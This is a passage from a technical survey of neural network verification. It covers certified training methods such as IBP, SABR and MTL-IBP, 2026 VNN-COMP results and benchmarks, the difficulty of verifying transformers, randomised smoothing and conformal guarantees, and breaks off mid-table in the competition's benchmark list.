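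Branch and bound splits a ReLU at zero because the function is exactly linear on each side. A smooth activation function has no such point, so GenBaB must also choose where to split, and further splits reduce the error of the linear relaxation but never eliminate it. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the search may never end.

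## Training networks that can be verified

How a network was trained strongly affects whether a verifier finishes in time. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same seven-layer design at ε = 2/255. The network trained on PGD examples had 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image proved only 1.2% of the first 500 test images robust. The network trained to be verifiable had 70.71% accuracy under attack, and the verifier proved 64.4% of the same images robust.

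The PGD-trained network may well be the more robust of the two. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) attributes the difficulty of verifying PGD-trained networks to large approximation errors, and Gowal and colleagues point to the number of unstable neurons. The two problems worsen each other, because looser bounds make more of the later neurons unstable.

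Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the network's outputs stay the same. For example, if a neuron passes on a value w between 1 and 3, one can replace it with 2 + ReLU(w − 2) − ReLU(2 − w), which always equals w but adds two unstable neurons. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of networks rewritten by ReluSplitter, which are harder to verify than the originals. Ordinary training optimizes only the scores on the training examples, and these don't depend on how many neurons are unstable.

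### Two approximations of the worst loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the average loss over the training examples. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which one can write in terms of the margins:

L(x) = log(1 + sum over rivals k of exp(−m(x, k))).

It is close to zero when every margin is large. To train for robustness, one would ideally choose the weights that minimise

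the average over training examples x of the maximum of L(x′) over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Finding that maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so both kinds of robust training approximate it. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD and minimises the loss at the point x_adv that the attack finds:

L_adv = log(1 + sum over k of exp(−m(x_adv, k))).

Certified training uses bound propagation to compute a lower limit M(k) on each margin over the whole ball, and minimises

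L_cert = log(1 + sum over k of exp(−M(k))).

The true worst loss lies between L_adv and L_cert. On the small two-input network with A at 2.5, the smallest margin is 0.5, so the worst loss is 0.47. L_adv equals this value if the attack reaches the edge x1 = 1, but is only 0.08 if the attack gets stuck at the origin. Interval bounds guarantee only that the margin is at least −1.5, so L_cert is 1.70.

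The same network shows how certified training changes the weights. Let w be the strength with which the hidden units read x2, so that

h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2).

The original network has w = 1. For any w from 0 to 1, B's true maximum is 2, because the terms in x2 cancel when both units are active. The interval bound on B is 2 + 2w, which is exact at w = 0, so the margin is at least 0.5 − 2w. Adversarial training at (1, 0) does not change w, because the loss there does not depend on w. Certified training lowers w, and once w falls below 0.25, interval arithmetic proves the property.

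However, the network no longer uses x2. If x2 helped to tell the classes apart, the network has lost accuracy to make its robustness provable, even though it was already robust.

### Interval-bound training and its schedule

Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that this kind of adaptation works on real networks. They minimised

κ·L(x) + (1 − κ)·L_cert,

with L_cert computed by IBP. The first term rewards accuracy on the unperturbed example and the second rewards provability.

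IBP is very loose on an untrained network, so they introduced the second term gradually. Training starts with ε = 0, where the two terms are equal, and ε slowly rises to its target while κ falls from 1 to a final value. They found that a final κ of 1/2 worked well, and that training with a larger ε than the one used for testing can make the network generalise better.

In the original method, raising ε took hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data. Later work shortened this by choosing starting weights that keep the intervals from growing too wide. Current training methods often begin with a few epochs of ordinary training, then raise ε exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that.

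Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. They measured these figures with a mixed-integer solver, because a network trained with one bounding method may be easy to verify only with that method.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure interval training tends to restrict a network more than robustness requires. Newer methods therefore use a loss somewhere between L_adv and L_cert.

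SABR runs IBP on a small box inside the perturbation ball. It first uses PGD to find a damaging point, then places the box around that point, moving it inwards if necessary to keep it within the ball. On the small network with w = 1, PGD might find (1, 0). A box of radius 0.2 would then be centred at (0.8, 0). Both hidden units are stable inside this box, and IBP gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin, compared with −1.5 for the whole ball.

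MTL-IBP computes both losses over the ball and takes a weighted average:

(1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_cert, with α between 0 and 1.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which introduced MTL-IBP, calls a loss "expressive" if a single parameter can move it continuously from the adversarial loss to the certified one. SABR is also expressive, with the size of its box as the parameter. In experiments by Melis and colleagues with a similar loss, lowering the parameter α (unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN) steadily raised accuracy both with and without attacks. Certified accuracy rose at first, then collapsed.

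The SABR and MTL-IBP losses are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. This does not affect the soundness of the final certificates, because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

Networks trained with MTL-IBP depend more on branch-and-bound verification than networks trained with pure IBP. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen and colleagues retrained an MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with its published settings. CROWN alone certified 50.09% of the test images, whereas the original publication reported 63.24% with branch and bound. For networks trained with pure IBP, CROWN alone certifies about the same percentage of images as the published results.

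### Why looser bounds can train better

De Palma writes that the loosest relaxations outperformed the others in training. This is surprising, because tighter bounds approximate the worst loss more closely. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) notes that most effective certified defences rely at least partly on IBP.

The main proposed reason is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to optimise, because it can jump when the weights change slightly. Training follows gradients, which don't reflect such jumps. CROWN's area rule is a simple example. Suppose a neuron's input lies between −1 and u. While u is below 1, the rule gives a lower line of slope 0, and the neuron's lower limit is 0. When u reaches 1, the slope switches to 1 and the limit drops to −1. IBP's lower limit stays at 0 throughout.

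Melis and colleagues also cite *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) for the finding that IBP-based training tightens a network's interval bounds, while training with other relaxations does not. The falling w in the small network is an example. IBP also takes so little compute that Gowal and colleagues could train larger networks and try many more settings.

Loose bounds are not always better. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the final bound. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods at 2/255, one CROWN-IBP network reached 76.78% accuracy and 59.86% certified accuracy, compared with 71.40% and 55.54% for an IBP network. The best CROWN-IBP runs at this radius kept a larger share of the CROWN bound until the end of training, while the best runs at 8/255 had to switch almost entirely to IBP. De Palma also mentions recent work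 that finds advantages in training with tighter relaxations and tries to ease the optimisation problems. The training procedure may therefore be more of a problem than tight bounds themselves.

### Current certified accuracies and their price

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen contributed six networks trained with MTL-IBP. For each network, α,β-CROWN tried to prove robustness on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

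| Data and ε | Network | Accuracy, no perturbation | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

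At 2/255, the standard CNN-7 beats both the best accuracy (81.55%) and the best certified accuracy (65.20%) that Melis and colleagues list for certified training in this setting, which come from two different networks. The wide version looks worse than the standard one, but it may be more robust, because the verifier timed out on some images and left them undecided. If every undecided image were robust, the true robust accuracy would be 74.61% for the wide version and 72.62% for the standard version.

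Making a network provable reduces accuracy much more at 8/255 than at 2/255. At 8/255, the standard network misclassifies more than two in five unperturbed photographs. De Palma's comparison of adversarially trained and provable networks of the same design shows how much of this error comes from requiring proofs. At 2/255, accuracy was 88.23% for the adversarially trained network and 81.55% for the provable one. At 8/255, it was 78.16% and 55.13%, a loss of 23 percentage points. Accuracy under attack also fell at 8/255, from 41.62% to 36.80%. However, the verifier could certify 35.8% of the first 500 images for the provable network at 8/255, and none for the adversarially trained one.

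De Palma recovers some of the lost accuracy by distillation, adding a loss term that pulls the provable network's last hidden layer towards that of an adversarially trained network. At 2/255, averaged over six training runs, this raised accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, accuracy rose by about one percentage point and certified accuracy hardly changed.

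Bound-based training need not reduce robustness to attacks. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that expressive losses can increase accuracy under attack when tuned to do so, but can greatly reduce it when tuned to tighten interval bounds.

ReLU networks may simply be a poor fit for the larger radius. SortNet uses a different design, in which no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. A margin above 2ε at the centre of the ball is then enough to prove robustness, without any search. SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than any of the ReLU networks above. At 2/255 it reaches only 56.94%. (Such designs, like the probabilistic method of randomised smoothing, work best for Euclidean balls.)

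### How much of the progress comes from tuning

Each training method can produce a range of networks, from accurate ones that can be proved robust on few inputs to less accurate ones that can be proved robust on many. Papers usually report one network per method, so a method can look better just because its developers chose a different balance between accuracy and provable robustness or tuned it more carefully.

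Kaulen and colleagues instead compare Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that no other network from the same method beats on accuracy or certified accuracy without doing worse on the other. To find each front, they ran an automated search over all the important settings, with 300 training runs per method and data set. They used fast incomplete verifiers during the search and α,β-CROWN on the networks that remained.

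The search beat nearly all the published results in the comparison. On TinyImageNet, it found a SABR network with 42.10% accuracy and 27.42% certified accuracy, while the best SABR network it was compared against had 30.58% and 20.96%. But De Palma had already reached 41.13% and 26.46% with plain SABR, only about one point lower on each measure. On the two small-radius benchmarks, SABR tended to give the best accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy.

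At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods in the main comparison contributed to the combined front. A well-tuned IBP network reached 35.35% certified accuracy, almost the same as the competition's MTL-IBP network, which reached 35.49%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. They followed it to compare their results with earlier ones, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. Every resulting front at 2/255, and almost every one at 8/255, was worse than the one tuned on the test set. They take this as evidence that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance, though having fewer training images may explain part of the drop. Ladner and colleagues do not report how Kaulen tuned the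 six competition networks, so those figures may be somewhat inflated too.

Random variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with three random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as 0.5 percentage points, so they disregard smaller differences. Melis and colleagues report an average gain of 0.37 points for their method on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which is below that threshold.

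### Proving as the bottleneck

About 5% of the 60,000 proof attempts on the six competition networks (2,994) timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these attempts used about 830 hours of computing. Kaulen argues in the competition report that better training has limited practical value if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computing, and offers some of these problems as a benchmark for faster verifiers.

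Kaulen and colleagues think training research should aim for networks that are quick to verify. Longer time limits allow more images to be certified but rarely change which training method looks best. When they cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the Pareto fronts stayed the same, while the total verification time for MTL-IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

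The team behind the verifier CORA developed set-based training, which also aims to reduce the computation needed for verification. Koller and colleagues want networks that a verifier can handle in polynomial time, without splitting the problem into cases. During training, they enclose all possible outputs for a perturbation ball in a zonotope. Their loss depends on both the position of this set, which determines accuracy, and its size. IBP training computes one gradient, at the worst output the bounds allow, whereas set-based training computes a gradient for each possible output and can point these gradients towards the centre of the set, so that the set shrinks. An earlier method, DiffAI, also used zonotopes in training, but only to compute a tighter bound on the worst case.

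Koller and colleagues report that the resulting networks perform competitively and that fast algorithms can verify them. Their team's VNN-COMP benchmark compares ordinary, interval-bound and set-based training on three image data sets. Its 180 instances have a total time limit of 1.5 hours, an average of 30 seconds each.

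## Larger networks, transformers and statistical guarantees

VGG-16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about twice as many as the next largest network that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition. Its benchmark has 18 instances, which allow changes to as little as one pixel or as many as all 150,528 input values (three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels). α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. When the benchmark first appeared, its widest instances allowed changes to just over 95,000 values, because perturbing the full image caused a parser problem, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022).

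Most of VGG-16 adds little difficulty when only one pixel changes, which helps explain this result even though α,β-CROWN timed out hundreds of times on the far smaller CIFAR-10 networks of the previous section. The first layer applies 64 filters, each reading 3 × 3 pixels at a time, so a pixel away from the edge affects 9 × 64 = 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The others keep the values they have on the original image. The affected area grows from layer to layer, but the box of possible inputs still has at most three dimensions.

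The radius matters just as much. If the ball for the small two-input network is centred at (0.5, 0) and has radius r, the inputs of both hidden units lie between 0.5 − 2r and 0.5 + 2r. Below r = 0.25, neither input can reach zero, so the network is linear over the ball and CROWN's bound is exact. Just above 0.25, both units become unstable. For almost any input to any network, verification is this easy below some radius. Ladner and colleagues do not give the radii for VGG-16, so the proof for all 150,528 values does not show how much change the network tolerates.

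Other benchmarks confirm that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 110 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 36 | 1 |
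| Lyapunov stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |

The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces. The Lyapunov benchmark has the smallest network, but its properties cover whole regions of a drone's possible states, and its time limits average 27 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for VGG-16. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its instances. The traffic-sign networks round values to −1 or 1, and no tool proved any instance for them. All 36 of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples.

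Training matters too, because it affects the number of unstable neurons, as in the two equally large MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues compared.

### Running out of memory

Standard implementations of IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN need all of their weight matrices and relaxation coefficients on a single graphics processor, so its memory sets a hard limit on the size of network they can verify (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

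At four bytes each, the weights of VGG-16 take about 0.55 gigabytes, which fits easily in the 24 gigabytes of memory on the processor that α,β-CROWN used in the competition. The coefficients that verifiers compute can need far more. If stored in full, a linear formula in all 150,528 inputs for each of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer would take about 1.9 terabytes, as would a zonotope with one noise symbol per input. Verifiers therefore have to exploit the fact that most of these coefficients are zero, handle neurons in batches, or fall back on intervals, which need only two numbers per neuron. The nnenum team reworked its convolution layers for 2026 to save memory.

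Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques for training large models to the software behind α,β-CROWN. Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among several processors, which compute their parts at the same time. Fully sharded data parallelism also stores the weights in parts on separate processors, but collects each layer's weights when the computation reaches that layer. Both techniques let a verifier handle larger networks but do not tighten the bounds.

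*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a framework that turns one verification problem into a sequence of smaller ones and passes these to an existing verifier. Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a system into parts and states an assumption about the values that pass between them. One proof shows that the first part always meets the assumption, and another shows that the second part is safe whenever the assumption holds.

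Choosing the assumption is the hard part. Suppose the first part of the small network ends at h1 and h2, and the second part computes the margin 2.5 − h1 − h2. The assumption that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2 is true, but it allows the pair (2, 2), which no input produces and which gives a margin of −1.5. The assumption h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is also true and gives a margin of at least 0.5. CoVeNN starts with an assumption and refines it until the smaller problems are accurate enough. On seven networks with 140 properties in total, it verified nearly seven times more problems than leading verifiers.

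### What makes transformers hard

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image models, are hard to verify even at much smaller sizes. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each by a vector. Each attention layer computes three more vectors for every token, called the query, key and value. The layer scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token's new vector is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by these numbers.

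In a ReLU network, the verifier only ever multiplies variables by fixed weights. In attention, both factors of a product depend on the input, once when queries meet keys and again when weights meet values. To bound such a product xy, let x lie between lx and ux, and y between ly and uy. Neither x − lx nor y − ly is ever negative, so their product is not negative either. Multiplying out gives a linear lower limit:

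xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly.

Starting from (ux − x)(y − ly) ≥ 0 gives an upper limit in the same way:

xy ≤ ly·x + ux·y − ux·ly.

If both variables lie between −1 and 1, these become −x − y − 1 ≤ xy ≤ −x + y + 1. At x = y = 0 the limits are −1 and 1, and the product is 0. At x = y = 1 the lower limit is −3 and the product is 1, a gap of 4, which is the largest error in this range. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter, which is why GenBaB's splits help. But each attention score is a sum of many such products, so their errors accumulate.

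Softmax causes a different kind of loss. Take two scores, s1 and s2, each between −1 and 1. The first weight is

exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2)).

Interval arithmetic, applied to the numerator and the denominator separately, puts this weight between 0.07 and 3.7, though a weight can never exceed 1. Dividing both by exp(s1) turns the weight into 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1)), and interval arithmetic then gives the exact range, 0.12 to 0.88. Even exact ranges leave out the fact that the two weights sum to 1. If both tokens have the value 10, the weighted average is always 10, but the separate ranges allow anything from 2.4 to 17.6.

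Winninger (2025) studies hybrid constrained zonotopes, which add linear constraints and binary variables to ordinary zonotopes and so can describe non-convex shapes. Existing versions need a mixed-integer solver to compute bounds, which takes exponential time. Winninger derives relaxations that take polynomial time, but concedes that their error may be excessive and that the method is not yet usable for large language models.

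Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply to each token's vector, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the input and may come close to zero. For instance, the vector (a, −a) has mean 0 and standard deviation |a|, so normalising it gives (1, −1) for any positive a and (−1, 1) for any negative one. A tiny change in a near zero reverses the output. (Real implementations add a small constant to the divisor, which turns the jump into a steep slope.)

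Batch normalisation avoids this problem. Once training is over, it uses a fixed mean and a fixed standard deviation, so it is a linear function, and bound propagation handles it exactly. The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP use it in place of layer normalisation. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, also made them very small:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
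| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Patches per CIFAR-10 image | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy, no perturbation | 59.78% | 62.21% |

Both models have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the team trained them mainly on PGD examples. The property is robustness at ε = 1/255, half the smaller of the two radii usually used for CIFAR-10. The team excluded images that PGD attacked successfully within 1,000 restarts and images that a method like CROWN could already prove robust. It kept 100 of the remaining images for each model and set a limit of 100 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of these 200 instances, on models with less than a thousandth of VGG-16's parameters. The filtering makes the benchmark harder than a random set of images, so the proportion proved is not the models' certified accuracy.

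### Language models

The perturbation ball has no obvious definition for text, because a word cannot be changed by 2/255 as a pixel value can. One choice is a list of permitted edits, such as replacing words with synonyms. Enumerating the possibilities soon becomes infeasible, since a 20-word sentence with ten options for each word has 10²⁰ versions. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) instead encloses the perturbed inputs in a zonotope and passes that through the model.

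The alternative is a ball around the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. Existing verifiers can work with such a ball directly, but a small one may contain no other token's embedding, in which case no user could type any of the perturbed inputs in it.

In the competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, verifiers check only small classifiers that run on a language model's output. The benchmark follows a general method by Casadio and others. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers, and a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs sorts the vectors into two classes. There are two classifiers, one to detect people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one to detect medical queries. For each sentence, the proposers generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters, words or the whole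 phrasing, and took the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the variants. The verifier must prove that the classifier assigns the same label to every point in the box.

α,β-CROWN found proofs for 418 of the 1,080 instances and counterexamples for the other 662. A proof covers the generated variants but not a paraphrase whose vector falls outside the box. A counterexample is a vector in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

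Work on complete language models has reached GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests its method first on BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with two layers and 4.4 million parameters, and then on GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The perturbations are small changes to the embeddings. For GPT-2, the property to verify is that the most likely next token stays the same. Computing how the scores of all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary respond to the input is intractable, so the method builds its zonotope for a limited number of them.

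At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 text samples. These certificates are not proofs, because the method relies on a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54%, but some certificates were wrong. A multiplier of 2 produced no known error in 450 tests on the two models, but this doesn't bound the error for other inputs.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* runs CORA on language models and obtains sound but incomplete answers. The NeuralSAT team has also proposed ZonoGPT, a way of representing sets of values in large GPT models.

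### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing only requires running the classifier, not analysing its internals, so it can be used on networks of any depth, including those with attention. However, it certifies a different classifier, built from the original one.

Let f be the original classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, and returns the label that f gives most often over all possible noise. Suppose that at input x, f returns class A with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g returns A at every input within Euclidean distance

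R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker moves the input by some vector of length r. This moves the centre of the noise by r in one direction and changes nothing in the directions at right angles to it.
2. Nothing is known about f except pA and pB, so assume the worst arrangement. A statistical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that A loses most if f returns A exactly where the noise in the attacker's direction is at most σ·Φ⁻¹(pA).
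3. After the move, the noise has to stay r further below that threshold. A's probability is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).
4. By the same reasoning, a rival's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ).
5. A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ is larger than Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ. Solving for r gives R.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16. If an attacker moves the input by 0.5, A's probability may fall to 0.91 and another class's may rise to 0.09. If the attacker moves it by 1.16, both may reach 0.5.

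A Euclidean radius of 1.16 cannot be compared directly with a maximum-norm radius of 2/255. The largest maximum-norm box that fits inside the Euclidean ball has a radius of 1.16 divided by the square root of the number of inputs. That comes to about 5.3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.8/255 for an image of the size VGG-16 takes.

Computing pA exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the method runs f on many noisy copies of the image and derives a lower bound that holds with a chosen confidence. If 1,000 copies all get the label A, then with 99.9% confidence pA is at least 0.9931. Setting pB to 1 − pA gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies the radius rises only to 1.91, so large radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. At this confidence, each certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong because of sampling error, so a test set of 10,000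 images could contain about ten wrong certificates.

The guarantee applies only to g, so f may still change its label after a tiny perturbation. Users must deploy g to get this protection, which requires running the network many times for each prediction, and the resulting vote is only an estimate.

Smoothing can also work on text, with random changes to words in place of Gaussian noise. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies that a language model's prediction stays the same for any sentence that differs from the original in at most d tokens. A number of tokens is easier for users to interpret than a distance between embeddings.

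### Conformal guarantees

NNV and its Python successor n2v offer a statistical method based on conformal prediction. NNV's team says the method scales better to large networks and inputs than NNV's star sets, but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Unlike randomized smoothing, it leaves the classifier unchanged but makes a weaker claim about the perturbation ball.

In the simplest version, one draws 999 random inputs from the ball, runs the network on each, and records the smallest margin, say 0.3. If one more input is drawn in the same way, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to have the smallest margin, so the new input's margin falls below 0.3 with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. This holds for any network, however large, and any sampling distribution, as long as it is the same for all 1,000 inputs. The probability is an average over all the samples one might have drawn. For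 the particular sample drawn, one can be more than 99.99% confident that at least 99% of the ball, as weighted by the sampling, has a margin of 0.3 or more.

Such a guarantee is much weaker than a robustness proof. In the small network, if A scores 1.99, B wins only in a thin strip along the edge x1 = 1, which covers about 0.25% of the square. The statement "at least 99% of inputs get the label A" is then true, but the network is not robust, because (1, 0) is a counterexample. PGD would find it in a few steps from most starting points. In an image's 3,072 dimensions, the region containing counterexamples can be far smaller, as Szegedy and colleagues' tests with random noise suggest.

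A conformal guarantee therefore suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise with a known distribution, but offers little assurance against an attacker who chooses the input. VNN-COMP allows only the answers sat, unsat and unknown, with no separate answer for conformal results. NNV's entry in the competition report does not show which of the tool's answers, if any, came from the conformal method.

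## How VNN-COMP sets and scores its problems

VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 symposium on neural network verification. The first edition, in 2020, was a "friendly" one without rankings. Eight teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) concede in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that this made the results incomparable. Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool themselves on rented cloud machines and ranked the results. They presented the results at a workshop on formal methods until 2023 and have presented them at the Symposium on AI Verification since 2024.

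### One edition from start to finish

*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) invited entries on 21 February. The rules were due by 1 May, new benchmarks by 8 May, the vote on those benchmarks by 29 May and the final tools by 30 June. In the end the tools arrived by mid-July, and the organisers presented the results on 24 July.

Participants discuss the rules in an online meeting and on GitHub. Many of the people who run the competition also enter it. In 2026, seven of the thirteen tools had at least one team member who co-wrote the competition report. The winner, α,β-CROWN, was not among those seven. The organisers publish all result files and scoring scripts, so anyone can recompute the scores.

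Since 2022 people have been able to propose benchmarks without entering a tool, which lets companies contribute problems. VNN-COMP requires proposers to supply networks, properties and a way to generate instances from a random seed. The organisers can use a new seed to draw fresh instances after the teams have chosen their settings, so no team can tune its tool to the exact instances. This was voluntary in 2021 and became mandatory in 2022. A new seed makes no difference to a benchmark with fixed problems, such as ACAS Xu, which always has 186 instances: four properties checked on 45 networks and six more checked on one network each.

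Teams may still tune their tools for each benchmark, and in practice for each network. Brix and colleagues note that this shows the tools at their best, whereas someone with a new problem has to find good settings among many interacting options.

The tool teams then vote on the benchmarks, with one ballot per team in 2025. Benchmarks that at least half of the participants choose go into the regular track. Others with at least one vote go into the extended track, which has its own ranking. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first edition with two tracks. The regular track has since grown from 12 benchmarks to 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026.

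Teams have a reason to vote for benchmarks that their own tools support. Even with the vote, one team can supply a large part of the collection. In 2026, the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators.

To submit a tool, a team provides the address of its code, the exact version to use, and scripts that install the tool and run it on one instance. The evaluation system starts a new cloud machine, installs the tool and runs it while the team watches the output. Teams can test as often as they like before the deadline. This costs money, so in 2026 the organisers published the evaluation software to let teams do more of their testing on their own servers.

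### Equal cost and limited time

The machines differ, but they cost about the same to rent. In 2022 the price was around three dollars an hour.

| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory | Graphics processor | Tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits within one benchmark can total at most six hours. A proposer could use six instances of an hour each, or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. For ACAS Xu, dividing six hours equally among 186 instances gives each one 116 seconds.

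Two benchmarks in the 2026 budget table exceed the six-hour cap. LinearizeNN has a total limit of 15 hours for 60 instances, and the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf has 11.5 hours for 69. Ladner and colleagues report both the cap and these totals but do not explain the difference. Nine of the leading tools solved every LinearizeNN instance, so the extra time did not separate them.

The time limits for the whole 2026 collection add up to 147.5 hours. A tool that used all of that time would cost the organisers about $440, at three dollars an hour.

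The organisers also correct for the time a tool needs to start. They run each tool on trivial networks and take its shortest running time as its overhead. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* explains that loading a machine-learning library and acquiring a graphics processor can take five seconds, but someone who checks many inputs in a row waits for this only once. In 2026 the overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. On the sentence benchmark safeNLP, which allows 20 seconds per instance, ACT would have lost more than half its time without the correction.

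Overhead is hard to measure fairly. In 2021 some tools started faster on the CPU than on the GPU, and the organisers subtracted only the shorter startup time, which put these tools at a disadvantage whenever they used the GPU. Third place that year went to either ERAN or OVAL, depending partly on how one measured overhead.

### What the 2026 collection contains

The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 instances. Seven of the benchmarks, with 903 instances or a quarter of the total, test whether an image classifier keeps its label under every perturbation within a given radius, in some cases allowing only certain pixels to change. They include benchmarks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, vision transformers, VGG-16 and traffic-sign networks. For traffic signs, the proposers picked three images for each of three networks and tested each image at radii of 1,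 3, 5, 10 and 15 brightness steps.

Some benchmarks still require the label to stay the same, but over a set of inputs other than a ball. In safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances, the inputs form a box around different wordings of a sentence. In MetaRoom, a robot's camera moves or turns slightly. The benchmark's proposers computed the range of values that each pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier must prove that the label stays the same for every combination of values in those ranges. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which helps explain why three tools solved 99 of the 100 instances. In another benchmark, a generative network slants a handwritten digit by varying amounts, and the verifier checks the classifier on all the resulting images.

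Other benchmarks test quite different properties. The table lists some of them.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Property to prove | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
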